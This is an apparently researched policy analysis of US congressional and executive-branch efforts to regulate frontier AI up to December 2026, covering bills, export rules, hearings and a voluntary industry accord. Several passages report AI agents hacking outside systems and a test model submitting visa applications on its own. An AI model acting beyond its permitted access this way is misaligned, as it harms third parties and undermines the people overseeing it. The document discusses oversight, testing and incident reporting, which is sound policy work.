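In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, chaired by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. Its report that December had 15 chapters and 89 recommendations. The task force favoured gradual, sector-by-sector rules, and none of the report's chapters dealt mainly with catastrophic risks from frontier models. The report mostly recommended further study of the most divisive subject, whether federal law should override state AI laws.

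The table follows the main items related to safety in the Senate roadmap and the House report.

| Recommendation | From | Furthest point reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work out when to require an evaluation before release | Roadmap | Bills introduced; no floor vote |
| Support better methods and standards for testing AI | Both | Committee approval in both chambers in 2024; not enacted |
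| Consider whether liability law needs new standards | Roadmap | Bills introduced or announced |
| Pass a comprehensive privacy law | Roadmap | House subcommittee approval in May 2024; the full committee cancelled its markup |
| Study existing AI regulation before deciding about state laws | Task force | The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state laws, and the Senate removed it |
| Monitor the risks of openly released models | Task force | Asked for no new legal duty |
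| Address harmful deepfakes | Both | Enacted in part, in May 2025 |

Among the measures on frontier models, the testing bills came closest to becoming law. On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills. One would have established the AI Safety Institute in law; until then it had existed only by executive action. Another would have had the government develop guidelines for outside auditors of AI systems. A third, by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, would have gone further by requiring companies to assess the risks of AI used in certain critical settings. In September, the House Science Committee approved its own bill for a federal AI testing centre.

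With these bills, the committees did roughly what Schumer had asked, and did so within three months of the roadmap. The bills then stalled, mostly because of the Republican opposition and lack of time already described, and all of them lapsed in January 2025.

The Thune and Klobuchar bill suggests that a party leader's support helps legislation a great deal but is not always enough. Thune became Senate majority leader in January 2025, with more control over the floor than anyone else. In September 2026, he and Klobuchar were still working on a successor to the bill and had not released it. Thune called it the "right approach" but would say only "we'll see" about whether it would gain traction, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

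### What became law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

The roadmap had asked committees to consider legislation on this subject, and Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the bill about a month after it came out. Despite this timing, the forums do not appear to have influenced the bill much. In October 2023 a student in Texas had used AI to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and one victim's family asked Cruz's office for help. Neither sponsor had hosted the forums, and Cruz was the senator who did most to keep other AI bills from passing. He held a hearing with victims in Dallas only after introducing the bill,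 so the hearing publicised the bill but did not prompt it.

The bill also had advantages that a frontier AI bill lacks. Victims could describe exactly what had happened to them, several large technology companies endorsed it, and Melania Trump campaigned for it at the Capitol in March 2025. The House passed it 409–2. It is a binding rule on the misuse of AI, carries a penalty, and will probably last. But it applies to people who publish images and platforms that host them, so a company could comply fully without ever testing a model.

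The defence acts contain many more AI provisions, most of which apply to the government. *‘It’s got everyone’s attention’*, an account of Congress's early work on AI, explains that the government can regulate its own use of AI far faster than it can regulate the industry. The act for fiscal year 2024 required the Pentagon to set up a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in the AI models it uses. The 2025 act declared that AI must not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 act created a Pentagon committee to study the future of advanced AI.

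That last act also restricted American investment in AI and other sensitive technologies in China, and left the Treasury to write the detailed regulations. So Congress can use a defence act to put duties on private parties and delegate the details to an agency, which is how an AI testing law would probably work. But these restrictions were meant to deny technology to a rival, and they apply to investors rather than to the companies that train frontier models.

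| Law | Connection to a forum or hearing | Did the meeting cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2024 | The four forum hosts proposed several of its AI provisions in July 2023, before the first forum | No, though the same senators were involved |
| Defence acts for 2025 and 2026 | They followed the national security forum by one and two years | Possibly in part, but the armed services committees write AI provisions every year |
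| TAKE IT DOWN Act | The roadmap raised the subject first; Cruz's hearing followed the bill | Probably not; the hearing may have helped it pass |

The 2024 act casts some doubt on the claim that senators needed the forums to legislate. Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young had agreed on statutory text two months before they met Musk and Zuckerberg. That text was modest, and a testing duty for private companies would have been much harder to write, but the senators did not produce one after the forums either.

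### The 99–1 vote

In 2025 Congress came much closer to blocking state AI laws than to passing AI rules of its own. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws into the year's main tax and spending bill. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on May 14, a week before one of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation. The House passed the bill by a single vote.

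Because this was a budget reconciliation bill, opponents could not filibuster it. Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the reconciliation rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him and abandoned it a day later. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

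The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clear he had lost, and other supporters presumably did the same. The vote shows that a majority would not block state laws with nothing to replace them, not that 99 senators wanted AI regulation. Still, by leaving the states free to regulate, the Senate did more for AI safety rules than all nine forums had. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later.

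Supporters of preemption tried again with the defence bill later that year and failed again.

### September 2026

The public debate changed abruptly in 2026. Over the summer, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the technology could threaten human survival. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, according to Sen. Gallego's office in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills already in the two chambers.

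The most promising effort was by Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold reported renewed disagreement over how far the bill should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). The negotiators were considering requiring developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm and letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

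Each side therefore had objections. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Many Republicans wanted the industry to lead. Speaker Johnson, who had hosted the dinner with Altman three years earlier, said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." President Trump called the alarm a hoax and said he already had tremendous power over AI companies. Several attendees told Roll Call that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15.

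By September 16, the chance to pass anything before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In a letter obtained by Solender (2026) for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their evaluation bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and Johnson had signalled that it would do nothing on AI before then. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) concluded that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before November was a fairly weak one about electricity costs.

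Most of the remaining hopes for legislation ended on September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the elections. Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between an election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass a separate AI safety bill by unanimous consent. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). At the White House, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed a voluntary accord.

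### The hearing on rogue agents

On September 30 a Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on AI agents that had hacked outside systems. It was more like Ribicoff's car safety hearings than the 2023 forums because it concerned specific incidents, the witnesses testified under oath, and the chair wanted a law. The day before, Hawley had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design.

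Two of the five witnesses, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, led organisations that test frontier models. Hobbhahn recommended putting evaluators inside companies while they develop and use models, and preserving the models' written reasoning so that investigators could trace what an agent had done. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a test written for human defendants. He wanted developers to be strictly liable, or responsible for damage even without proof of carelessness (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

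This advice was more specific than most of what senators had heard in 2023, but its effect on Hawley's fellow Republicans was less clear. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while the Democrats asked for mandatory standards. But Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, which is less divisive and might be easier to pass.

Altman did not attend the hearing. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. It also said it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", its third position in little more than three years. The private meetings may have mattered more than the hearing, but there is no public record of them.

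### The midterms and plans for a new committee

In October Cantwell published her own principles for AI law, which would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). In November the Democrats won both chambers. Bernie Sanders said AI had been a major campaign issue nationwide. After the election, several Democrats wanted the new Congress to start by creating a committee for AI.

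| Who proposed it | Body | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ruben Gallego | Senate select committee | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas and recommend legislation, with bipartisan leadership |
| Ben Ray Luján | Senate select committee | Give Congress a dedicated body to keep pace with AI |
| Ted Lieu | House select committee | Bipartisan work on AI, as he pitched it privately to Democratic leaders |
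| John Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | Keep constant attention on AI and complement existing committees |
| Chris Van Hollen | Joint committee of both chambers | Develop bipartisan legislation with advice from a range of experts |
| Elissa Slotkin | Joint committee of both chambers | Oversee AI safety, on the model of the old atomic energy committee |

Luján called in September for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, arguing that Congress could not keep up through its present structures (Keith, 2026). Hickenlooper raised the idea in a November 19 letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader, Schumer and Van Hollen (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan for a joint committee and for reviving Congress's old Office of Technology Assessment. He complained that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with AI (Giella, 2026).

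Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 (Newsweek, 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*). It is also a better precedent than it first appears, because it followed a temporary committee that produced a major statute in about ten months. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Senate set up a special committee on atomic energy under Brien McMahon of Connecticut. That committee wrote the Atomic Energy Act, and President Truman signed it the following August.

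McMahon's committee could send its bill straight to the Senate floor, and so could the permanent joint committee that the act created. Many select committees cannot. The House's select committee on competition with China, for example, investigates and makes recommendations, but other committees handle the bills. Gallego's proposal, with its subpoenas and "actionable legislative recommendations", sounds more like the House committee. It would have better tools for investigating than the 2023 forums, but like them, it could end with a list of suggestions for others to act on.

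Members of the joint atomic committee also came to champion nuclear power and grew close to the agency they were meant to supervise, a weakness that a new AI committee might share. Congress took away the joint committee's powers in 1977.

Members whose committees already have jurisdiction over AI have a reason to resist a new select committee. A future committee chair who expects to write a major AI law would have to give it up or share the credit, and Mayhew's theory suggests that few would do so happily. The new committee would also need time to hire staff and settle its boundaries with Commerce, Judiciary, Intelligence and other committees. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes Senate Democrats as divided over the quickest way to establish rules. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both said existing committees would keep an important role, perhaps to reassure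 their chairs.

A spokesperson for Schumer described a different plan to Newsweek, saying he had been working for months with incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda so that they could start in January. Schumer's victory over Van Hollen on December 1 makes that approach more likely. It would also avoid repeating the long preparatory phase of 2023 if the chairs already agree on text.

In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers had taken his company's chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Three House members also announced a bipartisan caucus on AI safety, an informal group with no power to approve bills.

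### Why so much talk produced so little law

Public opinion does not seem to be the obstacle, since 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI in a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites. The other explanations are harder to separate because several often applied to the same bill.

Divided jurisdiction slowed AI legislation. When Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill in June 2026, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead (Roll Call, 2026, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*). But the July 2024 bills had cleared the Senate committee with jurisdiction and still died because of objections on the floor, which a single AI committee would not have prevented.

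The dispute over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws, explains more of Congress's record since 2025. Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years. A commission of House Democrats that Lieu helped lead refused to support the draft, as did the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union. Obernolte and Lieu, who chaired the 2024 task force, thus took opposite sides on a question their report had left open. Many Republicans will not accept a federal law without preemption, and many Democrats will accept preemption only in return for strong federal rules. A bargain is possible in principle, but the longer states enforce their own laws, the more supporters of those laws have to lose.

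Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, argued that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and finance politicians' campaigns. He doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it". In August 2025 investors and executives launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Lobbying probably weakened bills and kept some from moving, as it did in California. But it doesn't always succeed, since much of the industry wanted the moratorium and lost 99–1.

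Congress passed no frontier AI law when Democrats ran the Senate and Republicans the House, and none when Republicans ran both, so party control alone does not explain the outcome. The more consistent obstacle was a group of Republicans, especially Cruz, who could block bills from the minority in 2024 and with Cruz as committee chair in 2025 and 2026. Trump's opposition then gave other Republicans little reason to break with him. The midterms ended Cruz's control of the committee's agenda, but Trump can still veto bills, and Democrats cannot override a veto alone.

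The lack of a visible disaster was a good explanation for Congress's inaction on AI safety until the summer of 2026. Solender notes that the two parties now pass major laws together most often in response to crises. Congress acted within three months of the thalidomide story. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Senate had several bills available and about two months before it left for the elections, but did not pass any of them.

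The differences between the two cases count against treating 2026 as a fair test. Thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, while the July hack did not meet California's threshold for a reportable incident. Kefauver's bill had already been through years of hearings, and President Kennedy wanted a law. In September 2026, the leading Senate bill was still unpublished, and the president called the danger a hoax.

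## AI rules and agreements made by the executive branch

While senators were holding their forums, the Biden administration tried to use existing laws to impose duties on AI developers. If rulemaking is more durable, some of those duties should still be in force. The two most ambitious measures came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports and surveys defence suppliers. One would have required developers to report on their frontier models, and the other limited where AI chips and models could be sent.

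### The 2024 reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it required the commerce secretary to make companies report on how they trained and protected their most capable models, and on the results of safety tests. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can support the national defence.

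BIS used that power on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. On September 11, it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

A company would have had to report if its plans for the next six months included a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or acquiring a computing cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would complete 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days, though real training runs are slower.

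The company would notify BIS every quarter and have 30 days to answer the questions BIS sent back. The questions had to cover the security of the training process, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

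The reporting burden was light. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The proposal also did not require any tests, a gap that Bourgon had pointed out in the executive order.

The legal argument was weaker. BIS reasoned that makers of aircraft, radar and security software would need these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether enemies could steal them, and what enemies could do with them. That is plausible, but it means treating a safety report as a survey of defence suppliers. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have decided, without deferring to BIS, whether the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed it to require such reports.

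The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took comments on its proposed rule until October 11, 2024, 25 days before the presidential election. It asked in particular about the quarterly reporting schedule, the storage of sensitive data and the thresholds. BIS had not finished the rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's AI order.

The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule, but BIS probably still had the power to write it, because it had also traced its authority to the Defense Production Act and to a 2012 executive order on using that act. Perhaps for that reason, the proposal was still in the government's regulatory agenda eight months after the revocation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Agenda entries are not binding, and there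 is no sign that BIS has finished the rule since.

To keep the rule out of the new Congress's lookback period under the Congressional Review Act, BIS would have had to issue it in final form by about the start of August 2024, nine months after the executive order. The quickest rule in GAO's sample took eight months.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required licences to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, exempted close allies from most of the restrictions, and limited how many chips most other countries could receive. It also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights for the first time. The weight controls came closest to a safety rule, because someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without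 the developer's safeguards.

BIS issued the export rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and receives public comments afterwards. Comments were due on May 15, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS could skip advance comment because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment requirements. The same exemption blocks the usual lawsuits challenging agency decisions as arbitrary, like the one insurers won over airbags in *State Farm*.

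The new administration abandoned the rule just as easily. On May 13, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce them. Several prominent American technology companies had criticised the rule, although other AI companies supported it, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

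But an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. A year after the release, GAO decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because it suspended duties for everyone the Diffusion Rule covered. GAO also found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it.

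GAO's decision had little practical effect, since the president would surely have vetoed any resolution to disapprove the press release.

On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescission removed the control on model weights but kept a few technical provisions, including a licence exception related to manufacturing advanced chips.

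### Trying to replace it

Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes a spring 2025 agenda entry in which Commerce planned a rule to rescind portions of the Diffusion Rule, to be followed by "a more streamlined framework". Commerce submitted a final rule under that entry for White House review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13.

Freifeld reported for Reuters that, under a draft other agencies had seen, a country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before it could receive 200,000 or more chips. People who had seen the draft thought it, too, was quite burdensome. The government gave no reason for withdrawing it, but a former official suspected disagreement within the administration. The withdrawal involved no change of president, lawsuit or vote in Congress, and the Diffusion Rule remained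 in the regulations for another eight months.

The rule that finally rescinded it also closed a gap in the chip controls. BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not legally buy by renting access to them in another country's data centre. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide such companies with computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

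This replacement has the same weaknesses as the Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule that took effect on the day of publication, with comments due two months later, and a future administration could stop enforcing it by press release. It is also a poor example of rulemaking by a specialist agency because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

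### Why these rules fell and another survived

Timing and legal basis are part of the explanation. Biden's officials published one measure eight weeks before an election and the other five days before a new president took office. Both measures depended on statutes that give the president wide discretion over national security, and a president with that discretion can usually stop using the powers it covers. They also issued the Diffusion Rule without notice and comment, so its opponents did not have to go through that process to get rid of it.

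But another interim final rule, which the same agency published on January 16, 2025, a day after the Diffusion Rule, is still in force. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories that make chips designed by other companies to presume that certain advanced chips need an export licence, unless an approved company designed or packaged them or other conditions are met. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended one of the rule's deadlines in April 2026, and in November it made the presumption harder to overcome.

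Late timing and a quick procedure therefore cannot fully explain why the Diffusion Rule did not last. The content of the two rules probably mattered more. BIS wrote the factory rule partly because companies had asked for clearer procedures, and the rule served both administrations' aim of keeping advanced chips out of China. The Diffusion Rule also restricted sales to friendly countries, which angered chip sellers and foreign governments. Patashnik's theory that policies last when they have supporters and few determined opponents fits both rules well.

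A rule's survival can also be misleading, because officials can loosen a rule without repealing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. In 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some applications. Companies still needed a licence, but it had become easier to get. A rule that required government approval for new AI models could likewise remain in force while officials approved every model.

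No AI safety rule has yet gone through notice and comment to a final version, so the examples above are not a fair test of ordinary rulemaking. A finished rule would have been harder to repeal, but an agency might have been able to ignore it almost as easily. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An agency could therefore disregard an AI rule, as Commerce disregarded its own regulation for 18 months.

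### The December 2025 order on state laws

President Trump has mostly relied on orders and agreements instead of new rules for developers. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order against state AI laws, which Congress had twice declined to override.

A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order gave work to federal agencies:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, which it did in January 2026.
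- The Commerce Department was to list state laws it considered onerous and make some broadband money unavailable to states that had them.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on what AI models may say.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override state ones.

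Only the last of these could produce a binding federal rule for developers. It would rely on a communications statute written long before modern AI, which is a weak legal basis after the net neutrality decision.

The lawsuits could have a longer effect than the order, since a judgment against a state law would stand even if the next president revoked the order. But because there is no federal AI statute for a state law to conflict with, the Justice Department has to argue that the state law violates the Constitution or an unrelated federal law. The order has not deterred California, where Newsom signed two more AI laws the following September.

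### Testing by agreement and the September 2026 accord

The government's testing of new models also depends on companies' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Work on the reporting rule ended with the change of president, but the testing continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. However, CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release.

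AI executives signed an accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, in response to that summer's break-ins. It contained four commitments and no dates. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The system revives part of the 2024 reporting rule, but developers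 would have no legal duty to report.

The first incident the task force dealt with involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that delays in notification "will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that delayed, and they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

The dates came in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to do:

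| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

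The promise to use external auditors goes further than SB 53, which requires no audits. But the companies can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, because no date is set for finishing an audit. The January standards are internal, and the companies have promised only to aim for the board meeting date.

There is no penalty for missing a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly broke its word might be at some risk. But nobody has tested whether that power covers a promise to the White House about safety controls.

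### How durable each measure is

| Measure | Binding on companies? | Survives a change of government? | Can officials update it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Only through existing powers, as with the 2024 survey | No | Yes |
| 2024 reporting rule | Never took effect | No | It would have let BIS revise the thresholds |
| AI Diffusion Rule | In law, but Commerce never enforced it | No, apart from a few provisions | Yes |
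| Draft chip rule of early 2026 | Never took effect | Did not last long enough to tell | Does not arise |
| Chip factory rule of 2025 | Yes | Yes, so far | Yes; BIS has done so twice |
| Remote access rule of November 2026 | Yes | Too early to tell | Yes |
| Trump's 2025 order on state laws | No | Too early to tell, but a successor could revoke it at once | Yes |
| CAISI testing agreements | No | Yes, once | Yes, if the companies agree |
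| September 2026 accord | No | Too early to tell | Yes, if the companies agree |

The chip factory rule is the only measure that has passed all three tests, but it has done so only since January 2025 and has not yet been in force under a new president who dislikes it. It applies to companies that make and export chips and does not apply to those that train AI models.

### The case for voluntary agreements

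Supporters of voluntary agreements can point to the accord that six of the most important AI companies signed in September 2026, the same month Congress failed to pass a safety bill. The companies expect to have auditors by the end of the year. An agency that started a rule on the day they signed would probably still be drafting its proposal. The government can also revise an accord as the technology changes, without waiting years or defending each change in court.

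Companies may also be more open if they do not expect a fine. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA and, within limits, avoid a penalty. Regulators therefore hear about near misses they would not otherwise discover. The July break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, so a voluntary system that collects such cases could be valuable even in a state with a binding law.

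The government can compel information as fast as it can negotiate for it, at least when a statute already gives it the power, so speed is a weaker argument for the accord than it appears. In 2024, BIS had sent companies a mandatory survey within 88 days of Biden's order, while the accord's first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing. But BIS could not have used a survey to order companies to hire auditors or install safety controls, so the accord covers some things that Biden's officials could not quickly require.

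The aviation comparison also partly weakens the case for the accord. Pilots report voluntarily, but within a system of licences, inspections and accident investigations that airlines cannot opt out of. An AI company can leave the accord if it finds an audit too slow or embarrassing, and a company that never signed has made no commitment. Altman went from asking for licences to calling government approval "disastrous" in two years, so a company's cooperation one year is poor evidence that it will cooperate the next.

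Companies may still keep their promises because they fear what the president could do to them. The federal government buys a great deal of AI and decides which chips Nvidia may export, and Trump has said that he has tremendous power over AI companies. That pressure could make the accord work better than its text suggests for as long as he wants it to. His successor would have the same power but would not be obliged to use it for safety.

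## What the pending AI safety bills would fix in statute and leave to agencies

None of the executive branch's AI measures is based on a statute written for frontier models, but several bills now before Congress would create one. Most would put some duties into law and order an agency to work out the rest. All of them will lapse in early January, but the new Congress will probably start from the same texts.

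### Bills and discussion drafts

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their evaluation bill in September 2025. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill.

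After seven weeks of feedback, they introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte's formal support. By early December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act.

The first table covers the introduced bills and Trahan's revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two newest. A dash marks a detail it does not give.

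| | Hawley and Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Energy Department | New under secretary in the Commerce Department | New Commerce Department regulator | New Commerce Department regulator |
| Main duty | Take part in federal testing | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, undergo audits | Undergo evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Get approval before releasing a model |
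| Who tests | The government | The developer, checked by outside auditors and licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers |
| Power to block a model | No release without taking part | Yes, by emergency order | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval |
| State law | No override | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
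| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | – | – |
| Start | Programme within 90 days | Emergency powers at once; frameworks and audits after a year | – | – |
| Left to the agency | The tests, and a plan for permanent rules | Minimum standards, licensing of verifiers, higher thresholds | Details of the evaluations | Details of evaluations and approvals |

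The discussion drafts include the strongest and the vaguest proposals. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released the text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The Senate's duty-of-care draft has no published text, so its column is based on press reports from before the talks stalled.

| | Obernolte and Trahan draft, June | Senate duty-of-care draft, September | SAFE AI Act draft, December |
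|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI | Probably the Commerce Department | CAISI and the commerce secretary |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, undergo audits | Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Meet federal safety standards before using or releasing a model |
| Who tests | The developer, checked by licensed private verifiers | In dispute | Government evaluators inside the companies |
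| Power to block a model | None in the official summary, apart from court injunctions | Yes, with a right to challenge it in court | Yes |
| State law | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides state AI laws | States may go further |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Not reported | Civil penalties, and liability for models' unintended actions against others |
| Start | Not given in the official summary | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
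| Left to the agency | Minimum standards, licensing of verifiers | Not settled | Safety standards, limits on the pace of development |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would write the least long-term policy into statute. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up its testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). Within 360 days it would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* lists licensing and a new agency among the options. Congress would then need to pass a second statute to create that system. Testing first is sensible if nobody yet knows which rules would work, but Congress might never pass the second statute, given its record on AI.

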